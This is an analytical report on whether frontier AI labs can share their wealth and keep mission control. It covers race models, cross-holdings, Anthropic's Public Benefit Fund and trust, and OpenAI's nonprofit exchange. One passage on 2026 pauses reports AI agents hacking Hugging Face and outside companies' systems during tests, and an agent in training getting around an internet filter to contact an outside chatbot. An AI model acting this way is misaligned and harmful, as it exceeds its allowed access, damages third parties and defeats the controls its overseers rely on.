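A published rule can limit the damage. Anthropic's rule lets the board give its public benefit subsidiary up to a further 2% each time the share price rises by 50%. If the price rose tenfold, the board could make five of these gifts, and other shareholders would own about 10% less of the company than they would have without the gifts. Investors would have little reason to pay much less for the shares in advance, because each gift would come only after they had made a large profit.

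## Whether competition leaves a single lab room to share

A lab that could afford to give away shares might still refuse, because a rival that gave none away would gain on it. How much this matters depends on how close the race is and how much each lab minds losing it, and sharing can change both.

### How the race model works

Bova and colleagues adapted their model of the windfall clause from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In both versions, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

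A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity (how much it minds losing) if another team's AI succeeds.

Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8, lab B has 0.5, both know this, and both have an enmity of 0.6. If A chose complete safety, B could win with a safety level just under 0.7. That would give B a payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.4 if it let A win. So A has to cut its safety to 0.5, the level at which B no longer gains by overtaking it. B would then have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.2, which is the same as a 50% chance of 0.4 from letting A win. A wins the race, with a 50% chance of disaster.

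A's safety is its lead divided by B's enmity (0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5), up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity were 1, A's safety would be 0.3. If it were 0.3 or less, A could be completely safe.

The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
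|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The model assumes that a lab with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. The comparisons are more useful. Lower enmity always makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to this when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners.

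They were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that can't tell how close the race is has less reason to gamble on a small advantage. But secrecy may be harmful if labs are trying to cooperate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share a risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can check what the other is doing.

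### How sharing could slow a lab or ease the race

If sharing leaves a lab with less money for computing, its capability falls. In the two-lab example, suppose A's capability drops from 0.8 to 0.7. Its lead shrinks to 0.2, and its safety falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If B's capability drops by the same amount instead, A's lead grows to 0.4 and its safety rises to 0.67. Sharing that reduces a lab's computing budget therefore makes this race more dangerous if the leader does it, but safer if the runner-up does. A leading lab that wants to share should do so in ways that don't reduce that budget, such as a gift of shares.

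Sharing can also reduce what a lab loses when a rival wins. Suppose B's owners care only about money and would get nothing from A's victory, so B's enmity is 1 and A's safety is 0.3. If B owned 20% of A, it would receive a fifth of the prize when A won, so B's enmity would fall to 0.8 and A's safety would rise to 0.375. If B owned half of A, A's safety would rise to 0.6. If A owned part of B instead, safety would not improve while A was ahead, because A sacrifices safety only to stop B from overtaking it.

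Cross-holdings, where labs own part of each other, can ease a race even between selfish owners, whereas the windfall clause model showed that promises to the public cannot.

The people running the labs may be less selfish than this. According to the journalist Andrew Moran, Amodei said on the day of Anthropic's listing that he wanted to improve the whole industry, whether his company was ahead or behind. Someone who fully meant that would have an enmity close to 0. But the investors who had just bought $81.3 billion of the company's shares probably care more about whether it wins.

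Shared ownership also would not remove all of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the contest for the prize from two other influences on a lab's speed, which are how much the lab discounts the future and how much of the harm from a disaster falls on others. A company that owned every lab would have no rival to beat, but it might still take risks that would mostly harm other people.

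### What the labs' investors already own

Several large companies already have stakes in more than one lab. Google runs a frontier lab and owns 13.4% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each backed both Anthropic and OpenAI.

These stakes are probably too small to ease the race much. Suppose Google's lab were the runner-up to Anthropic, and Google would gain nothing from an Anthropic win except through its stake. A 13.4% stake would lower Google's enmity from 1 to about 0.87. With a lead of 0.3, Anthropic's safety would rise only from 0.30 to 0.35. If the closest rival were OpenAI, which has no known stake in Anthropic, Google's stake would make no difference.

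Commercial ties between labs are even less likely to help. SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, sells Anthropic large amounts of computing power. It may also be a large customer. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two clients, widely thought to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. SpaceX therefore has good reason to want Anthropic to survive, but a computing contract doesn't give it a share of the gains if Anthropic wins.

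Computing suppliers may prefer a faster race. Yeni Şafak points out that Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. If the labs agreed to train fewer large models, these companies' shares in a lab might be safer, but they would sell less computing and their data centres could be left half empty.

Economists have studied whether companies compete less when the same investors own them. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that shared ownership made American airline tickets 3% to 7% more expensive on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022, finding that the result came from the airlines' market shares and not from who owned them.

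Drug development is a closer comparison because companies there also race to finish first. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor studied pharmaceutical startups that shared a venture capital investor. When one startup pulled ahead, the investor tended to hold back the lagging startup's competing projects, for instance by withholding money. This is good evidence that common owners can ease a race, at least when they control the lagging company's funding.

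The labs' common owners have much less control. Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, and Microsoft appoints no directors at OpenAI. Index funds own shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and increasingly in Anthropic, so they should care much less than the founders do about which company wins. But the founders can outvote them at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic. Investors could still refuse to fund a lab that had fallen behind, as the venture capitalists did, but the companies that backed both OpenAI and Anthropic have so far continued to fund both.

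### If every lab gave the same percentage

If one lab fears that giving away shares would make it fall behind its competitors, all of them could give away the same percentage. OpenAI reportedly proposed this kind of arrangement, with a 5% public stake in each leading American lab. Artvoice names Anthropic, Google and Meta as the other companies OpenAI had in mind, but a source said the Trump administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake.

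The proposal makes most sense if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather all of them gave shares than none did, but does best by keeping its own while the others give. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that supporters of racing also see the pace of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, because they think each side should race whatever the other does. The paper rejects this view, arguing that racing may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race too.

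Giving shares may not be much of a dilemma either, at least at 5%. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to its own fund, subject to shareholders' approval, without waiting for rivals to do the same. A month later, its IPO still attracted far more orders than it could fill. Anthropic still owns the fund, so this was a smaller sacrifice than OpenAI had proposed. But it is fairly strong evidence that a leading lab can set aside 5% even if its rivals don't, when investors are enthusiastic.

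Labs may even compete to look generous. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that both companies outlined plans to share their wealth as they prepared to list on the stock market. A lab that offers nothing while its rival offers 5% could face more hostility from politicians and find it harder to hire people who care about the public.

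Larger gifts would be harder for one lab to make alone. A lab that has given away 5% of itself has to sell about 5% more shares than an identical rival to raise the same amount, and a lab that has given away half has to sell twice as many. A rule that applied to every lab therefore matters much more for a plan like Bernie Sanders's than for Altman's.

Giving away the same percentage of shares would cost some companies more than others. Suppose a technology company is worth $4 trillion and its AI lab accounts for a quarter of that. Giving away 5% of the company would cost its shareholders $200 billion, or 20% of the lab's value. An independent lab worth $1 trillion would give up only $50 billion. The larger company could give away shares in only its lab, but then it would have to separate the lab from the rest of its business and persuade the other companies that the split was fair.

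Labs could also make their promises conditional, so that nobody gives anything until every lab has signed. This protects the labs that sign early but lets any single lab block the plan. If each of six labs had an independent 80% chance of signing, there would be only a 26% chance that all six did. The promises could instead take effect once labs with, say, 80% of the industry's revenue had signed. One reluctant lab could not stop the others then, but it could keep its own shares and still benefit from what the others gave. A law would prevent this, at least for the companies it covers.

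### Chinese and open-weight developers

American law can't make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot give shares to an American fund. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, grew from 13% of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in April to more than half in August. An American lab already has to justify charging more than these competitors, and it may resist anything that would widen the price gap.

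Giving away shares doesn't make a model more expensive to run. Even a 5% tax on sales would raise prices by only about 5%, far less than Moonshot's discount. Chinese competition is a better argument against rules that delay new models, because a delay gives other developers time to catch up.

Chinese developers may need advanced chips more than cheaper capital. American export controls have limited their access to these chips, and a developer that can't buy enough of them gains little when its American rivals find it slightly harder to raise money.

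Open-weight developers may matter more by driving prices so low that no lab has large profits to share.

### When competition law gets in the way

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading labs agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that the labs had conspired to limit what was on sale. When Amodei called for voluntary cooperation between labs in September, he wanted the government to grant a legal waiver, Hindustan Times reported in *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*

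An agreement to give away the same percentage of shares looks less risky because it doesn't fix prices or limit production. Labs could reduce the risk further by asking Congress for a law that applied to all of them. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition.

Cross-holdings are harder to reconcile with competition law. A company may not buy shares in another if this may substantially reduce competition, and a stake large enough to make Google much less eager to beat Anthropic might do that. A regulator worried about prices could therefore oppose the same shareholding that a researcher worried about a reckless race would favor. In 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of a case about Google's search monopoly. It dropped the proposal in March 2025, partly out of concern about unintended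 effects on AI.

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

Labs have made other expensive promises that competition might force them to abandon. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes its replacements, which include nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside reviews in certain cases. Some of the safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

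The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. The newsletter objects that everyone in an arms race can say that stopping alone would only change who leads. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, but the timing doesn't prove that investors asked for the change. The company's prospectus takes a similar position on slowing development. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will slow down only with the rest of the industry.

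The race model gives Anthropic's argument only limited support, because a leading lab can sometimes make disaster less likely by dropping out. Take three labs with capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, each with an enmity of 0.5. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2. If it drops out for good, the next lab leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 40%, and even the lab that dropped out gains, with its expected payoff rising from 0.2 to 0.3. Anthropic's argument works only if the remaining labs are much less careful than Anthropic, but the model assumes that all labs fear a disaster equally.

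OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on its own in 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. After its models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

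OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Altman had also called 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public", though Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already suggested it wouldn't be ready until the following year.

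OpenAI could still raise money after these decisions. In November investors valued the company 47% higher than in March, although it had reportedly hoped for a higher valuation. So a leading lab acting alone can sometimes delay valuable work and keep its investors.

Self-interest may explain part of this restraint. In the model, a disaster harms every lab equally, but OpenAI had to answer for what its agents did to Hugging Face. Another attack could bring lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers. A lab has less self-interested reason to pause when the harm would fall mostly on other people or could not be traced back to it.

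Neither company stopped releasing models altogether. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. It explained that he was mainly concerned about future models that could fully automate AI research. The distinction is coherent, but it allowed Anthropic to sell its newest product while calling for restraint on the next generation.

A lab with a four-month lead could lose half of it by pausing for two months, while giving away shares would take no time and would mainly reduce the owners' wealth. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is therefore weak evidence that competition would stop it from giving away 5% or 10% of the company.

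The pauses of 2026 are equally weak evidence that labs would give up a large stake. A lab can end a pause as soon as a rival gets too close, and managers can order one without asking shareholders. Owners can't take back an irrevocable gift of shares, so they have more reason to oppose it even if it would barely slow the lab down.

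## Whether promises to share survive success

Few of the labs' promises to the public are irrevocable gifts, which owners can't take back. Most of the shares that Anthropic and OpenAI have set aside still belong to a company, its founders or a foundation with close ties to it. Whether the money reaches anyone else depends largely on who can require it.

The table values Anthropic's shares at the $83 offer price.

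| Promise | Who made it | Is it binding? | Who can enforce it | Transferred so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund: 5% of Anthropic (about $70 billion), with optional additions | Anthropic | Only partly: the company has issued the shares, but to its own subsidiary | Anthropic's board, and shareholders indirectly | About 847 million shares to the fund |
| 80% of the founders' wealth (at least $100 billion) | Anthropic's seven founders | No known contract | No known outsider | Founders still hold most of their shares |
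| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match (perhaps 7% of Anthropic) | About half of the employees, and Anthropic | Yes, once a charity has the shares; the match is probably a contract | The employees and charities involved | Unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares: 26% in October 2025 | OpenAI | Yes, the foundation owns them | The foundation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware | The shares; grants of $41 million in 2025 |
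| OpenAI Foundation's warrant, a right to more shares after 15 years if the price rises more than tenfold | OpenAI | Yes, if the price rises enough | The same | Nothing yet |

If the foundation bought no new shares in OpenAI's two funding rounds of 2026, its 26% stake has fallen to about 22%, worth $275 billion at the November valuation. In 2025 it gave about 25 cents in grants for every $1,000 it owned at the end of that year. It has since committed $1 billion, according to Boston 25 News.

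### How Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund grows

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its IPO. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. Anthropic gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. The fund is not allowed to use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic needed its stockholders' approval to issue the initial 5%. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* says the company's filing eight days later stated that the shares would go to the fund. Mint later reported that Anthropic had issued them, so the stockholders had presumably approved by then. Those stockholders were founders, employees and private investors, so people who bought in the IPO had no say in the gift.

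After that, the board may add 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. This rule can be read in two ways. If each step is 50% higher than the last, the steps come at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline, and a company that tripled in value would pass two. If each step is half of the original baseline, they come at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline, and the same company would pass four.

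| Value compared with the baseline | Fund's stake if the steps compound | Fund's stake if each step is half of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

These are the most the board could give, ignoring dilution. In Mint's summary, the board may act each time the share price rises by half, which fits the compounding version better. With a baseline of $1.5 trillion, a company that tripled in value would have a fund worth $405 billion under the compounding version and $585 billion under the other.

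The baseline matters too, and Anthropic did not disclose it in October. It also did not say whether the fund's stake would have a ceiling, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. If the baseline were the $58.90 per share that investors paid in May, the first step would be at $88.35, and the shares closed above that on their first two days of trading. If it were the IPO price, the first step would be at $124.50.

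The board can decline to add anything, whatever the baseline. Zinner explains that the founders have enough votes to choose three of its seven members, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four. None of the seven is accountable to the people the fund is supposed to help.

### Whether a fifth of Anthropic serves the public

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will be dedicated to the public good. That figure includes earlier promises by founders and employees. Sultan and Shah note in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that it excludes any shares the board adds later.

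If 847 million shares were 5% of the company, Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares in October, counting options and shares it had not yet issued. The founders held about 1.7 billion, and 80% of those would be 1.36 billion, or 8% of the company. Together, the fund and the founders' pledge would make up 13%. For the total to reach 20%, employees' pledges and the company's match would have to supply the other 7%, or nearly 1.2 billion shares worth about $98 billion at the IPO price.

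That is plausible. About half of employees take part in the matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, and the match was once very generous. Anthropic's early job advertisements offered to add three shares for every one an employee donated, on up to half of the employee's grant, so someone with 1,000 shares could pledge 500 and the company would add 1,500. Later advertisements offered one for one, on up to a quarter of the grant. If the whole 7% came from pledges matched three to one, employees themselves would have pledged less than 2% of the company.

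The 20% is a reasonable count of what people have promised, but some of the promises are much more binding than others. Employees can't take back shares they have given to a charity, but the founders could change their minds, and their pledge is the largest of the three parts.

The founders' pledge covers their wealth rather than a fixed number of shares. It has been public since at least June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported it. Tax rules make the pledge somewhat easier to keep. A Californian founder who sold $100 of shares that had cost almost nothing would have about $63 left after tax, but could give the full $100 to charity and might also get a tax deduction. Without a deadline, though, a founder can give nothing for decades and still be keeping the pledge.

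### What became of earlier pledges

The Giving Pledge is the best-known promise of this kind. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, and its signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Musk signed in 2012 and Altman in 2024. The organisers call it a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), by the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, found that of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given away at least half of their wealth, including gifts in their wills. Among the living Americans who signed in the first year, only the former hedge fund manager John Arnold and his wife Laura had done so.

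The living signers haven't broken their promise, because they can still give the money when they die. The record of the 22 signers who have died is better evidence, and it suggests that a little over a third of signers do what they said. But that is a small group, and the institute had to estimate fortunes and gifts that families often keep private.

The same study found that the 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 283% richer since 2010, or 166% after inflation. Their wealth grew by more than 9% a year before inflation, even after their gifts, so they would have had to give away about another 9% every year to keep it from growing. This could be even harder for Anthropic's founders, since the company's share price rose almost sixfold in the 14 months before the IPO.

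The original signers gave away an estimated $206 billion, but about 80% of it went to private foundations, many of which the donors control. These foundations can keep most of the money invested for years. In the same way, a founder could meet the 80% pledge by moving shares to a foundation with a friendly board, long before anyone affected by AI received a payment.

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015 but delivered only about 14% of it in cash. Some may have stopped giving because the company had begun raising money from investors, but they were enthusiastic about the mission and could afford to pay.

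Pledges work better when they specify when the money is due. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, asks members to sign a binding commitment to donate part of what they receive when they sell their companies or shares. Members commit while their shares may still turn out to be worthless, and owe the money as soon as they have the cash to pay it. Anthropic's founders could do something similar by donating a set percentage of their shares each year.

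### A company's own fund or an independent charity

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns completely. Anthropic's other shareholders therefore still indirectly own the shares it holds, and they have lost very little until it gives something away. If the board closed the fund and cancelled those shares, the other shareholders' percentages would go back up. American tax law similarly allows Anthropic a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said in an Associated Press story that the announcement reflected "more of an intention to do things in the future".

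Anthropic's defence is that an LLC can give by investing in companies, supporting charities or paying individuals, and can change its approach if AI affects workers in unexpected ways. Katherina Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that the structure is more flexible. Mark Zuckerberg and other technology billionaires have used LLCs for the same reason.

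Mittendorf adds that an LLC can make payments to individuals that an ordinary charity could not. This is true of some payments, but charities can already give cash to people in need. GiveDirectly, an American charity, sends money to very poor households with few conditions. Anthropic would need an LLC mainly to pay people who aren't in need, for instance through a dividend for everyone in a country. A charity could provide much of any help Anthropic wants to give workers who have lost their incomes.

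An independent charity would also have to follow stricter rules:

- A private foundation generally has to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year. For the fund, that would be about $3.5 billion at the IPO price. An LLC has no minimum.
- A charity has to publish an annual tax return listing its grants and its best-paid staff. An LLC can disclose much less.
- State attorneys general can take a charity's directors to court if they misuse its money. They generally have no such power over a company's private subsidiary.

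Anthropic has promised to publish details of the fund's governance and a report on its public benefit work, but Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accused it of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who leads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was more welcoming, but said he would not get too excited before seeing what the fund did. He would like it to support existing nonprofits that do good work, and warned against the "arrogance" of technology founders who assume they will be equally good at philanthropy.

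The people the fund might help have no obvious way to force it to pay. In its explanation of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Delaware also lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. In a listed company, a group needs only $2 million of shares to sue on this ground, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the IPO price. A charity or a few wealthy supporters could meet that threshold. But the law gives directors wide discretion over the balance, and most stockholders would gain financially if the fund never spent anything.

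Google tried a similar arrangement after its IPO in 2004. Its founders hoped to devote about 1% of the company's equity and profits to philanthropy, and they set up much of Google.org as part of the company so that it could invest in businesses and lobby as well as make grants. *Google Finds It Hard to Reinvent Philanthropy* (*New York Times*, 2011) describes how, within a few years, Google.org moved away from some of its broader aims and towards projects that Google's engineers could build. Engineers may have been the best thing Google could contribute, but people running a fund inside a company will tend to notice problems that suit the company's skills. Those running Anthropic's might find it easier to subsidise Claude for nonprofits than to pay people whose jobs Claude has replaced.

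The fund will also depend on Anthropic letting it sell shares. The company doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu, so the fund will have to sell shares or give them away before it can help anyone. If the share price had fallen, or Anthropic wanted to sell new shares itself, the board would have a defensible reason to delay the fund's sales.

Anthropic could make the gift firm and still keep some flexibility. For example, it could move half of the shares to an independent charity now and keep the rest in the LLC for purposes that a charity couldn't serve. It might refuse, mainly because it could no longer reverse that half of the gift.

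### What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up

OpenAI's nonprofit started with a much stronger claim than Anthropic's fund has. Under the capped-profit structure, it owned everything that remained after investors and employees reached their caps, so its share didn't depend on a board choosing to give. In 2025, when OpenAI removed the caps to satisfy investors, the nonprofit exchanged that claim for 26% of the shares and the warrant.

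Suppose investors and employees could receive at most C dollars in total, and the company turned out to be worth V. The nonprofit would have received V − C under the old structure and 0.26V under the new one. The old claim is worth more when V is greater than C divided by 0.74.

OpenAI never published the total of its caps. Fortune reported in 2023 that Microsoft would stop receiving profits once it had recovered its $13 billion investment and earned another $92 billion, and that other investors would stop at $150 billion. The total is $255 billion. The table starts from this figure and assumes that later investors would have been capped at ten times their money. The last column uses OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, at which a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion.

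| Caps included | Total of the caps | Old claim is worth more above | Old claim at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those reported in 2023 | $255 billion | $345 billion | $995 billion |
| Also the $46.6 billion raised or promised in 2024 and 2025 | $721 billion | $974 billion | $529 billion |
| Also the $122 billion raised in March 2026 | $1.94 trillion | $2.62 trillion | Nothing |

The nonprofit exchanged a claim that would now be worth nearly $1 trillion, under the caps on investor returns reported in 2023, for one worth about a third as much. But if OpenAI had kept raising money with a cap of ten times, each new dollar would have entitled investors to up to ten more dollars ahead of the nonprofit. In that case, after the March round, the old claim would have been worth something only if the company's value rose by more than half. This is a good argument for the exchange if OpenAI needed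 that much money and couldn't have raised it with lower caps.

These figures undervalue the old claim in one respect, because they don't account for uncertainty about the company's final value. For the middle row, suppose OpenAI is equally likely to end up worth nothing or $1.8 trillion. Its average value is $900 billion, which is below the $974 billion threshold, and the new stake is worth $234 billion on average. The old claim would pay nothing in the first case and $1.08 trillion in the second, or $540 billion on average. Greater uncertainty about the company's value therefore means that the nonprofit gave up more.

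The warrant returns some of this if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, from a starting price that valued the whole company at roughly $500 billion. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the warrant covers. Allowing for new shares, the price had about doubled by November 2026. It would need to grow another four- to fivefold by 2040, or a little under 12% a year, which is ambitious but not extraordinary for a technology company.

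The warrant would have to be enormous to match the nonprofit's old claim, though. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion and the caps came to $721 billion, the nonprofit would once have been entitled to $4.3 trillion. Its 22% stake would be worth $1.1 trillion, so the warrant would have to give it almost another two thirds of the company.

OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to the exchange, and two attorneys general allowed it after negotiating conditions, so OpenAI did not break its promise in the way a company breaks a contract. But the same board was responsible for defending the nonprofit's claim and for the company that wanted to remove it. An independent charity with the same claim could have refused or demanded a much higher price. A binding promise is therefore weaker than it looks if the company making it has influence over whoever receives it.

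### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued. He said its leaders had accepted his money for a charity that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, then used it to build a business that enriched themselves and Microsoft. By January 2026 he was seeking up to $134 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, as long as he controlled it, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI.

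In March 2025 the judge refused to stop OpenAI's reorganisation while the case continued, but allowed parts of the case to go to trial. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for bringing a claim usually starts when the person knew or should have known about the problem, and OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, almost five years before Musk first sued.

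The verdict therefore gives little evidence about whether OpenAI betrayed its founding promise. On appeal, Musk would first have to overturn the finding about timing, and would probably then need another trial to prove the rest of his case.

Timing is likely to be a problem for other promises to share too. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in stages between 2019 and 2025. At each stage, a supporter could reasonably have waited to see what happened. By the time the money was large enough to justify a lawsuit, the first change was years in the past. O'Keefe and colleagues had relied on a three-year deadline for lawsuits to protect a windfall clause from shareholders who regretted it, but such a deadline can also block lawsuits from people who want a company to keep its word.

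Few people can bring such a case. American courts usually leave enforcement of a charity's purpose to attorneys general, and donors can sue only in limited circumstances. Unusually, Musk had made a large early donation, had a written record of conversations with the founders and could afford years of litigation. Members of the public, who were supposed to benefit from OpenAI's work, had none of these advantages.

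A judge who agreed with Musk would also have had trouble finding a remedy. Hundreds of investors and thousands of employees had acquired shares in good faith, and OpenAI had spent most of the money on computing. Even an order for OpenAI to compensate the foundation would have reduced the value of the foundation's own 22% stake in the company, by about $22 billion if the payment were $100 billion.

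A written windfall clause would avoid some of these difficulties. It would name the charity that could sue and state how much the company owed each year, and each missed payment would usually start its own time limit for suing.

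## Whether control reserved for a mission holds under commercial pressure

Power over a lab's decisions is useful only if someone exercises it in time, sometimes within days, and against people who built the company and stand to lose a great deal. Money is different, because a court can order a company to pay years after it broke a promise. Anthropic has reserved some power over its decisions for a trust, and OpenAI for a foundation. The trust and the foundation can each choose most or all of their company's board, but neither employs the researchers who train the models.

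### Who can do what at Anthropic

| Holder | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Elect and remove four of the seven directors, and advise the company | Manage the company, set its strategy or dismiss its chief executive |
| The seven founders (one Class F share) | Cast 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | Elect or remove the trust's directors |
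| Public shareholders (Class A) | Cast the other 49.9%, together with founders and employees who own Class A shares | Outvote the founders when most of them agree |
| Other employees (Class E) | Vote on a few specified matters | Vote on general matters with these shares |

The trust and the founders can fill the whole board between them, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Outside investors had their own seat before the IPO. Holders of preferred shares (the kind that private investors usually buy) elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, while holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Shareholders now fill the investors' former seat, the board's seventh, in a general vote that the founders can decide.

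The founders' share always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many shares Anthropic issues. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back their share without payment after another 450 days. The founders' control would therefore last about a year and a half after most of them had left, although the Los Angeles Times puts it at about three years. The trust's share has no expiry date.

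All this protects Anthropic well against outsiders. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus acknowledges that the structure could make it harder to force an unwanted merger or remove directors.

The trust's position is less secure. It has existed since 2023, but the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026. By early October one of its four seats was empty again. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and under the rules then in force the chief executive broke ties. If that rule survived the IPO, the trust can be outvoted whenever it is slow to fill a seat.

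Trustees receive pay only for their time. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, Anthropic said that trustees choose their own successors "in consultation with the company". Lichtenberg lists the others as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth position was vacant in October. None of the four became known for AI research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In a technical dispute, the trustees would have to rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them or bring in outside experts.

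### Who could take the trust's powers away

Anthropic created the Class T share in 2023 and let the trust's powers grow in stages. Under what it called failsafe provisions, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

The power to override the trustees is hard to find in Anthropic's public documents. The certificate of incorporation in force before the IPO let shareholders convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. loops concludes that the override power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trust too weak to act against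 people with a lot of money at stake, even if its drafters meant well.

The founders' new share makes their consent much more important. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that required 75% of the general vote (a made-up figure, but a common supermajority), other shareholders could not reach the threshold alone, because they have at most 49.9%. The founders would need another 24.9% of the vote, or about half of the Class A votes, and they already own many of those shares.

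So if the founders' share counts in that vote, they can protect the trust from every other investor, but they are also the only people who could lead a successful campaign against it. This works well if the main threat to the mission is impatient shareholders, but poorly if it is the founders changing their minds.

### If the trust wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that should bring in billions of dollars. The trustees think it needs three more months of testing, and the founders want to release it now.

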